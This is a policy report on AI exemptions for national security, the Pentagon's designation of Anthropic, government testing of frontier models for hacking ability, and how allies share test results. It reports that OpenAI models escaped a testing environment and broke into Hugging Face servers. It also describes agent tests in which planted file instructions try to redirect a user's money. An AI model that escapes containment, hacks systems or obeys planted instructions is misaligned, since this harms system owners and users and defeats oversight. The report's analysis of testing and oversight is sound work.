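Burke's reported remarks covered threats and uses but not limits on those uses. The omission matters more for police work than for tank detectors, because police mostly watch residents of the minister's own country. A model that searches bank records for scammers also searches the records of many people who have done nothing wrong.

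Terrorism is both a crime and a threat to national security. If police use AI to look for a bomb plot, law enforcement rules apply, but the same search by an intelligence agency may fall under a national security exemption, a clause that excludes military, defence or intelligence use from an AI law or treaty.

### What the exemptions exclude

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged and excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as armed forces.

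The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble explains that the Act still applies to a system sold for both military and civilian purposes. If police use a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use, and the police must make sure the system complies.

The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed immediately, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Article 3 excludes national defence. It also lets governments leave out activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions.

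"Related to" is a looser test than "exclusively", so the treaty lets governments exempt more. But it also sets a condition that Article 2(3) lacks. The condition mostly repeats obligations that governments already have, though critics can cite it against them.

### One model, two buyers

A company might sell a public hospital in an EU country an AI model that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The AI Act classes emergency triage as high-risk, so once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the company would have to manage the model's risks, document its data, build in human oversight and show that the product meets the rules before selling it. The hospital would have to assign trained staff to supervise the model, keep its logs, report serious incidents and assess how its use affects patients' rights.

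The country's defence ministry then wants the model for field hospitals. If the company builds a version for the ministry alone, the Act does not apply to that version. If it sells the ministry the same product it sells the hospital, the company still has to meet the Act's requirements, because the product is not exclusively military. The ministry does not take on the hospital's duties in either case. But if army doctors later use the military version on civilians after an earthquake, the Act applies to it, and someone has to make it comply.

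A wounded soldier could pass through both the military and the civilian hospital in a week. If the model wrongly puts him last in the queue for treatment, he is in the same danger at either hospital, but the Act requires only the civilian hospital to report the error.

Governments defend the exemption mainly on grounds of secrecy and responsibility. The Act requires providers to register many high-risk systems in a database, show technical documents to regulators and report serious failures. Such records for a targeting system would show an enemy what the army has and where it fails. The EU's founding treaty also makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Because governments are accountable for stopping attacks, they want to choose their own tools. The laws of war apply to military AI even though the Act does not, and most allies have a treaty obligation to review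 new weapons for legality.

One objection to the national security exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act is that the exempted government itself decides when to apply the label. Officials can describe surveillance of a protest or a border as national security, and secrecy makes it hard for anyone affected to find out and object. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security when it orders phone companies to hand over data in bulk. It is not settled how far that reasoning limits the exemption.

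Governments have good reason not to publish test results, but an inspector with security clearance could read them without making them public. Britain already has an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose staff inspect how the intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers. A similar office could check whether an agency had tested an AI system and whether anyone was supervising the system. The exemptions allow governments to set up such a check but do not require it.

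### Anthropic and the Department of War

A supplier can also set limits in its terms of use. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a Romanian account citing Al Jazeera, reported that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude models in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader.

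In February the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and let his department use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused and wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States.

On 3 March, Hegseth used two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designations bar its products from the department's contracts, including work done by other contractors. Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

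The department argues that it must be able to rely on a model in war, because people could die if the model refuses an instruction during an operation or its maker objects to the mission. In November its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out managing battles and developing weapons. He argued that this made the company a risk, since the department's suppliers mostly make weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His list of forbidden uses is much broader than the two limits Anthropic says it asked for, so the two sides also disagree about which limits were in dispute.

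Anthropic argues that the government punished it for its views, using laws meant for hostile foreign actors. The company estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

Courts split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California permanently blocked the designation under one law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The judge called that designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

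On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explained that the act covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the person need not intend harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two incidents helped to persuade the majority. In one, researchers at a government agency put questions to Claude and it would not answer them. In the other, Anthropic said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the act required malice.

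The majority's reading is very broad. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates. Every software supplier does something similar. The law firm asked whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection is now also a supply chain risk.

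The government's conduct also weakens its case. It kept working with Anthropic after the designation, and the NSA, part of the same department, was reportedly testing Mythos. The majority was not persuaded by the continued work, which it considered limited. The department had a fair point that a general should not have to negotiate with a supplier during a war, but it could have addressed this by ending its own contract, without barring other contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

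On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this one likely to succeed because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the request was pending and the designation upheld in Washington remained in force.

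Allied agreements would not have settled the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, because Anthropic wanted stricter limits than the allies had ever asked of each other. Neither NATO's principles nor the Political Declaration forbids fully autonomous weapons or has a specific rule on domestic surveillance. The Pentagon's demand to use AI for "all lawful purposes" is compatible with NATO's principle of lawfulness as written.

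The designation still affects allied companies. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned businesses inside and outside the United States to find out where they use Anthropic's products in American government work. A British engineering firm with a Pentagon subcontract may have to remove Claude from that work if the department tells it to, even if Britain's defence ministry has no objection to the model.

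## How governments test frontier models for security risks

American and British testers often receive a frontier model with its safeguards reduced or switched off, to learn what someone could do with it after bypassing them. They set it tasks, such as breaking into a copy of a company's network, and count how often it succeeds. British testers publish many of their results and have no say over the model's release. In the United States, the head of an intelligence agency has been responsible since June 2026 for comparing a model's results with a secret threshold. A model that exceeds the threshold enters a process whose rules are also secret.

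### American testing before June 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was public, so a company knew before training whether the rule would apply. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as PPC Land reported.

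The United States relies on voluntary agreements between developers and the Commerce Department's evaluation institute, now called CAISI, to test frontier models. The institute signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before release, and staff from other agencies can take part, in classified settings if necessary. A developer can release its model regardless of the findings. The Commerce Department reportedly removed the announcement of the May agreements from its website soon after posting it.

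CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations, including a 2025 evaluation of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Days after Trump signed his own order on frontier models, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on its assessments, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

### One model's path through Executive Order 14409

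Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Much of the order concerns a clearinghouse for software flaws and the defence of government networks. Section 3 contains the testing scheme, which officials were given 60 days to set up. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each welcomed the order as an important step.

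Suppose Larkfield, an imaginary American company, is finishing a model called Heron and plans to release it publicly on 1 November. The scheme is voluntary, so Larkfield first has to decide whether to tell the government about Heron at all. It would like to know whether Heron counts as a covered frontier model, but the threshold is secret. The newsletter hightechir pointed out in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a company can find out only by taking part, which Larkfield decides to do.

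Heron is then tested against the classified benchmark. Under section 3(a), the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop and maintain a process for assessing "advanced cyber capabilities". Heron's skill at designing biological viruses would not count, however great. Officials choose the hacking tasks, the number of attempts and the pass mark, and they can change all three later. They share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so Larkfield might learn that Heron exceeded the pass mark but not by how much.

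The NSA's director decides whether to designate a model, and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order sets no deadline for the decision and does not require written reasons. Its wording also leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both. Suppose Heron narrowly exceeds the threshold and the director designates it on 1 October.

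Larkfield can now give the government access to Heron for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that Larkfield and the government jointly choose for early access. The 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model, although commentators often describe them as 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners have the model to themselves. If officials receive Heron on 5 October and keep it for the full period, the trusted partners get it on 4 November, three days after the planned public launch. Larkfield would have to postpone the launch or ask the officials to finish sooner. The order also calls for "appropriate" restrictions on how officials use the model, which leaves open whether an NSA analyst could use Heron to look for flaws worth exploiting.

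Next, Larkfield and the government choose the trusted partners. The company might propose its largest customers, such as a bank and a cloud provider, while officials might prefer a regional power company. The order gives two aims for the choice, secure innovation and stronger critical infrastructure, but no criteria for choosing between candidates and no way to settle disagreements. It also does not limit the choice to American organisations, which mattered to allied governments.

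Finally, Larkfield wants to release Heron to everyone. The scheme doesn't require government approval for this, because section 3(c) rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or clearance. But section 3(c) limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that other laws give to government departments. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic. If Larkfield thinks the designation was a mistake, it cannot rely on the order in court, because under section 5(c) the order creates no enforceable rights.

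### What changes when an intelligence agency leads

The order gives the Commerce Department, through NIST, a consulting role in designing the tests and the framework, but Commerce is not among those the NSA's director must consult when making a designation.

There is a good case for putting the NSA in charge. Its staff break into real networks as part of their work, so they can tell whether Heron has found a new method of attack or an old one that every competent defender blocks. They also know of flaws and hostile operations that CAISI's civilian researchers may never hear about. But other agencies could already join CAISI's classified tests, so the government could have had much of this expertise without changing who was in charge.

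The change of leadership matters more for openness. NIST is a standards body, and outsiders can criticise and reuse the methods it publishes. An intelligence agency usually keeps its work secret unless it has a reason to disclose it. Both the NSA and CAISI have their own interests in the models they judge, but publishing an evaluation gives readers a chance to spot the bias.

The order's scheme is also narrower than CAISI's work, which includes testing for biological and chemical weapons risks. Those tests can continue under the voluntary agreements, but a bad result would not make a model "covered". Open-weight models may also fall outside the scheme. According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the framework applies to certain models whose developers do not release the code, although the order makes no such distinction.

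Authority over the testing may have changed more than the testing has. Semafor reported on 4 August that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. It also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. This is odd, because the order directed officials to design the framework "with AI developers".

### What Britain publishes

UK AISI has published enough detail about its main cyber test for outsiders to debate the results. The test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The AI agent receives tools and a goal, and must work out each step itself.

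| Model | Published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, so the first two rows show the same model at different stages of its development.

A model must be very reliable at each step to complete a long chain of them. If it had the same chance of succeeding at each of the 32 steps, and one failure ended the run, it would need a success rate of 96.3% per step to finish the attack 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish it 60% of the time. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of complete attacks. In real runs, some steps are harder than others and a model can retry, but the calculation helps to explain why scores on such tests can jump after a modest improvement.

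Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A score of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally capable, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about 37% of such comparisons. The results show that these models can complete the attack, but they are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is twice as good.

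Small differences matter less to an attacker who can keep trying. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one complete attack. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the security team. The Last Ones did not test this risk, since its simulated network had no human defenders and lacked some common defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI cautioned that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

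The two OpenAI models that broke into a better-defended simulated network in December 2026 reduced that doubt. But the builders of a simulated network know that a route to the goal exists, while a real network may have none. Tests on simulated networks also don't measure how often criminals will attempt attacks, whether they can get past a model's safeguards, or how much damage they would do once inside a network. A government needs to know all of this before it can use a success rate in a decision about release.

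In Britain, no such decision follows automatically from a score. UK AISI has no legal threshold and cannot require a test or delay a launch. A company that disputes a British result can still challenge the number of runs or the absence of defenders in the test, which Larkfield could not do with the American benchmark.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

The administration finished its framework by its 1 August 2026 deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials went over it the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

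TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. This is a reasonable defence of secret test tasks. If a task required a model to break into a router through a flaw known to the NSA but not to the manufacturer, publishing it would reveal the flaw to Russian hackers and show them what the NSA can do. Published tasks also end up in training data, so a high score may show only that a model was trained on the answers. And a developer that knew the exact pass mark could train its model to score just below it.

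These arguments do not explain why the procedure has to be secret. A hostile state gains little from knowing how many days a review lasts or who hears an appeal. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepted that review before release is reasonable, but asked whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could say what makes a model covered, how long the review can last, how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, what a developer can do about a wrong decision, and what the public will learn. Nobody outside the process could answer these questions from the order. About 100 organisations already had early access, without any published criteria for choosing them.

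De Mooy proposed publishing thresholds while keeping test methods secret, as the United States has long done with encryption exports. Companies could look up the key length that brought a product under the export rules, while the government's methods of assessing encryption stayed classified. She also proposed a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. Developers would receive a written explanation, with secrets removed, and could appeal to another government authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

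The comparison with encryption is helpful, but a model's hacking ability is harder to measure than a key length. A manufacturer knows the key length from its own design, while a model's measured hacking ability depends on who tests it, with which tools and for how long. Computing power is easier to measure, which is why the Biden order and the EU's AI Act both use it. But De Mooy noted that developers can deliberately stay under a computing limit, and that cheap additional training can change what a model does without exceeding the limit. She would therefore use a published limit only as a first screen, followed by tests of dangerous capabilities.

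A public threshold could be based on Britain's results. For instance, officials could announce that they will consider designating any model that completes a 32-step attack on an undefended simulated network in at least half of its runs. They could keep the network's details secret and change them for each test. Larkfield could then build a similar range and estimate how Heron would score, while a hostile state would learn little beyond what UK AISI has already published. Some companies would aim to score just below the threshold, so officials would also need to be able to designate a model for other stated reasons.

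The proposal to allow release once time runs out is riskier, because testers might discover on the last day that Heron can do something terrible. But the government would still have its other legal powers, one of which it used very quickly in June. The rule would mainly stop officials from delaying a model's release indefinitely by not reaching a decision.

Secrecy also hinders safety research. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the lawsuit over the framework, contrasted the government's silence with the disclosures of 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and two outside evaluation groups published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts. Researchers working on this kind of failure cannot tell whether the government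 tests for it.

### How voluntary the scheme is

On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It did so at the government's request and told the government who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

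Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* used these events to argue that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank opposes Trump on most issues, but its argument does not depend on that opposition. It accepted that a government may need to act against a dangerous model, and that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. It objected that a president could use secret rules to favour a friendly company, or to give a new model to one political party but not the other before an election. It presented both abuses as hypothetical.

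"De facto licensing" fairly describes the GPT-5.6 launch. OpenAI could have refused the government's request, but that government had just forced a rival to withdraw its best models. The episode came before the framework was finished, so it shows only how officials behaved without written rules. A framework with a fixed deadline might have shortened OpenAI's wait.

The scheme could also fail if the government stopped threatening to use other powers, because a company in a hurry could then skip the review, as companies can in Britain. Congress could deal with both problems by passing a licensing law that made testing compulsory and limited what officials may demand. The administration has ruled out compulsory testing in its order.

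### What the court documents show

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, asked four government bodies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued them on 1 September. It wanted the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the scheme, but said it did not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to process the request quickly. Protect Democracy hoped to have the records by the end of September.

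The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the index that came with the reply. One record is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record on the scheme's legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies about trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release.

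The first message about trusted partners in this index dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing organisations before they had finished writing the rules. The last is from 17 September, which suggests that the scheme was in regular use. The government also said that the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the national cyber director's office. If developers mostly propose existing customers, a rural hospital or small utility that has never bought a frontier model is unlikely to be considered, although Trump told officials in the same order to help such organisations get access.

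The reasons for withholding the framework are harder to follow. One is the exemption for national security, which covers only properly classified information. Yet Protect Democracy pointed out in its complaint that in August a White House official had defended not publishing the framework by saying that the government would not "broadcast" documents to everyone merely because they were unclassified. Perhaps the official was speaking loosely, or somebody classified part of the document later. Another is the exemption for internal deliberations, which fits a draft order better than a finished framework that officials had already presented to companies.

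Protect Democracy may still lose, because the government needs only one valid exemption to withhold each record, and American judges usually defer to it on classification. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed in early November. By early December the public had access to an index describing the framework but not to the framework itself.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. An ally planning to test an American model cannot find the answer in any public document.

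### Outside auditors and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quoted:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
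2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

If Larkfield joined the accord, its auditor would check whether Heron's classifiers block hacking requests and whether staff would notice if Heron left its testing environment. The NSA's benchmark instead measures how well Heron can hack, whether or not those protections work. Unlike the executive order's tests, the accord therefore covers the risk that a model misbehaves without any attacker telling it to.

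The accord is a fairly weak check on the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor, including an undemanding one. The findings go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires publishing them. Financial auditors have similar conflicts of interest, but they work to common standards and can face penalties for a bad audit.

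On 3 December, officials met the companies to agree dates. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". That may well be right, but a bank deciding when to replace its encryption would want to know how the government reached that view.

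Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The task force does not test models. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reported that the task force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents.

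Clayton, a former corporate lawyer and financial regulator, became intelligence director in August, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He already coordinates the NSA's intelligence work, so his appointment gives intelligence officials a leading role in AI policy as well as in testing. The other leaders Trump named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none is from the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. The Pentagon's representative, Emil Michael, has publicly defended his department's exclusion of Anthropic and will now help advise on policy for Anthropic and its competitors.

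Under its charter, as the Wall Street Journal described it, the task force is to look for ways to strengthen the government's response "under existing authorities". That could lead to better incident reporting or a published framework, both of which the president can order. A right of appeal that a company could enforce in court would probably need a new law. De Mooy pointed to one bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. The bill uses a published computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure used in the Biden order that Trump revoked.

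## How allied governments share what their tests find

China signed the Bletchley declaration on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit. It was not on the list of participants for the next day's closed session, where a smaller group discussed how governments could test AI models for risks to national security. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took part. All the Five Eyes countries were there except New Zealand.

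The British government chaired the session. According to its *Safety Testing* (2023), governments would make sure that outsiders tested the frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release. They would share the results with other countries where a model "will be deployed", if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

The arrangement could reach many countries, since companies sell chatbots almost everywhere. But the participants said only that they would "plan to" share results, and the government that holds a result decides whether sharing it is appropriate. The arrangement also left most of the testing to the United States, where most of the developers are. If the United States tested a model and kept the result, Germany would have no grounds for a formal complaint.

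Governments can share findings only about models they have tested. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The Logic later reported that eight developers had agreed to let the British institute check their products before launch, but that the institute then had trouble getting access.

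Since the Bletchley summit, allied governments have had three main ways to share test findings: agreements between pairs of institutes, an international network of institutes, and Five Eyes intelligence channels.

### Agreements between two institutes

Britain and the United States have agreed to share information and develop evaluations together. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published reports on both. Little information is lost when two institutes test a model together, because both have the transcripts and can question the developer.

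When only one institute has tested a model, what it can tell the other depends partly on the developer. Companies normally provide unreleased models in confidence, and UK AISI relies on their cooperation, so it has a strong reason to withhold details that a company wants kept private. The findings that are shared usually go to the two institutes' technical staff and the officials they brief. Other people can read them only if a report is published.

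The American side of this channel has probably weakened since June 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director designates covered frontier models, and the NSA's British partner is GCHQ, not UK AISI. Results on the classified benchmark are therefore more likely to reach the British government through the intelligence agencies than through CAISI. This is an inference from who holds the results, and CAISI and UK AISI may have found other ways to share them.

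Britain's agreement with Canada also dates from 2024. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which has the same initials as the American centre, is part of the federal innovation department and has an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI company. In July 2025 it signed a $1 million partnership with UK AISI to fund alignment research, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Joint research helps both institutes, but it does not give Canada the British testers' findings on particular American models.

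### The international network

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, which had attended the closed session at Bletchley, are represented only through the EU.

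In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. On testing, members might share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate". The founders qualified the other three priorities in similar words, so no member has to share anything.

The network's most visible work has been three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot on a single model, in November 2024. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) described it as a "proof-of-concept". In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation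 AI models* (2025) does not name the United States among the participants in that test. The United States is not among the participants in the third test either, although it remains a member of the network.

The third test was the largest and dealt with AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. In one, led by Singapore, testers checked in nine languages whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but the agent might open a file containing a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Still others were vague, such as a request to send information to someone who shared a name with several other people. A safe agent would ask which one the user meant. The tools were simulated,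 so no real money could move.

According to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, only slightly more than in the other languages overall. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for the closed model and 35% for the open-weight one. In an earlier exercise based on conversations, the best results reached about 99%.

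The low pass rates are less alarming than they sound because they do not reflect only dangerous behaviour. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some tasks, if it could not use its tools. The results are only loosely comparable with those of the earlier exercise, because the models, topics and amounts of data were different.

The testers also used two AI models to judge the agents' behaviour. These judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. An institute that relied on an AI judge could therefore tell its allies that a model was safer than a human reviewer would have found it.

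In the cybersecurity strand, led by Britain, three members ran two open-weight models on the same hacking exercises and varied the settings. Raising the randomness setting made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. The testers found that between 13% and 40% of the tasks a model failed involved bugs in the test computers, so some of those failures may have made the models look less capable than they were.

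Without such details, officials in one country can't interpret another country's results. Suppose British testers report that a model completes an attack in 30% of runs, and Japanese testers report 10% for the same model. The difference might come from a bug in the Japanese test or a more generous setting in the British one, and officials who compared only the percentages could not tell.

These joint tests help allies compare findings, but they don't identify dangerous products. The participants took most of their tasks from public datasets. They published the results but replaced the models' names with letters, so a French official, for example, cannot learn from them which model to keep out of a hospital.

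In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The trade publication MLex pointed out the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The founders had written about minimising harm from advanced AI, while the British announcement was mostly about measurement, public trust and adoption. The new name describes the joint tests better, since they had always been mainly about methods.

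The members completed their first best-practice guidance when they met in Seoul in 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarised its advice on choosing benchmarks, making evaluations comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs. It is meant for evaluators outside government as well as the institutes.

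Six of the ten members are outside Five Eyes: France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. They help write the network's methods and can read what it publishes, but membership gives them no right to the Five Eyes countries' classified findings. This is not due to a lack of skill, as the EU's AI Office was one of the three members that ran the hacking exercises, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). France, Japan and South Korea have their own agreements with the United States on protecting classified information. These make sharing possible, but an American official still has to approve giving them a particular report.

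### How much the network could carry

Thurnherr (2025) argued in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that both institutes would benefit from sharing some categories of information with the network, withholding others and deciding the rest case by case. The Canadian institute proposed more specific rules in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada in July 2026. It wanted evaluators to be as open as possible by default, but to withhold dangerous datasets, attack methods that could help criminals, and enough of their test questions to stop developers from training models on the answers.

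The Canadians proposed sharing different information with the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to fix a flaw. The public might learn how testers built a dataset of questions about weapons without seeing the questions. Testers could send the details of a safeguard bypass securely to the developer or to the network's members. If members adopted this proposal, they could use the network to share warnings as well as advice on methods.

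AI developers have considered similar tiers for biological tests, but would restrict sharing by default. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, proposes sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that this would not create a hazard. The Canadian approach requires a reason for withholding a finding, whereas the companies' approach requires showing that releasing it is safe, which is much harder when nobody knows how an attacker might use it.

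The companies have good reason to be cautious about sharing instructions that could help somebody build a virus. They have less reason to withhold the fact that a model failed a test, which an ally needs to know before deciding whether to use the model. The network's size adds to the risk of sharing a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards, because ten governments are more likely to leak it than two, and a single leak would give it to the people the test was meant to help stop.

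### Intelligence channels

Five Eyes grew out of a 1946 agreement under which Britain and the United States share signals intelligence by default and withhold it only in exceptional cases. The same channels can carry AI findings that no institute would publish, such as the exact text used to bypass a model's safeguards, or an intercepted message showing that a hostile state already uses it.

Readers of a classified report need a security clearance and a reason to see it. An agency that receives a report normally needs the sender's permission to pass it on to another country. If the NSA tells GCHQ about a serious flaw in a model, Britain may therefore be unable to warn France, even if French hospitals use that model.

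The same rules can exclude an institute's own staff. British vetting can take months and usually requires several years of UK residence, which is a problem for institutes that recruit from abroad. The person who best understands a flaw may not be allowed to read the intelligence about who is exploiting it. Researchers with clearance can't discuss the details with colleagues who lack it.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because few people can check a classified test. For example, testers might report that a model succeeded in 10% of attacks without noticing that a broken computer had distorted the result. An official who read the figure might reasonably trust it more because it was secret.

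The agencies need this channel. Publishing an intercepted message can reveal whose phone they are tapping, and publishing a bypass before the developer has fixed it would let criminals use it. These risks justify hiding the source and the method of attack, but not always the fact that a model is unsafe to use. An agency under pressure may still find it easier to classify the whole report.

### The UK–Canada partnership

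Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026, with plans that draw on both their institutes and their intelligence ties. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) set out three areas of work. The two governments will:

- develop compatible security standards for AI;
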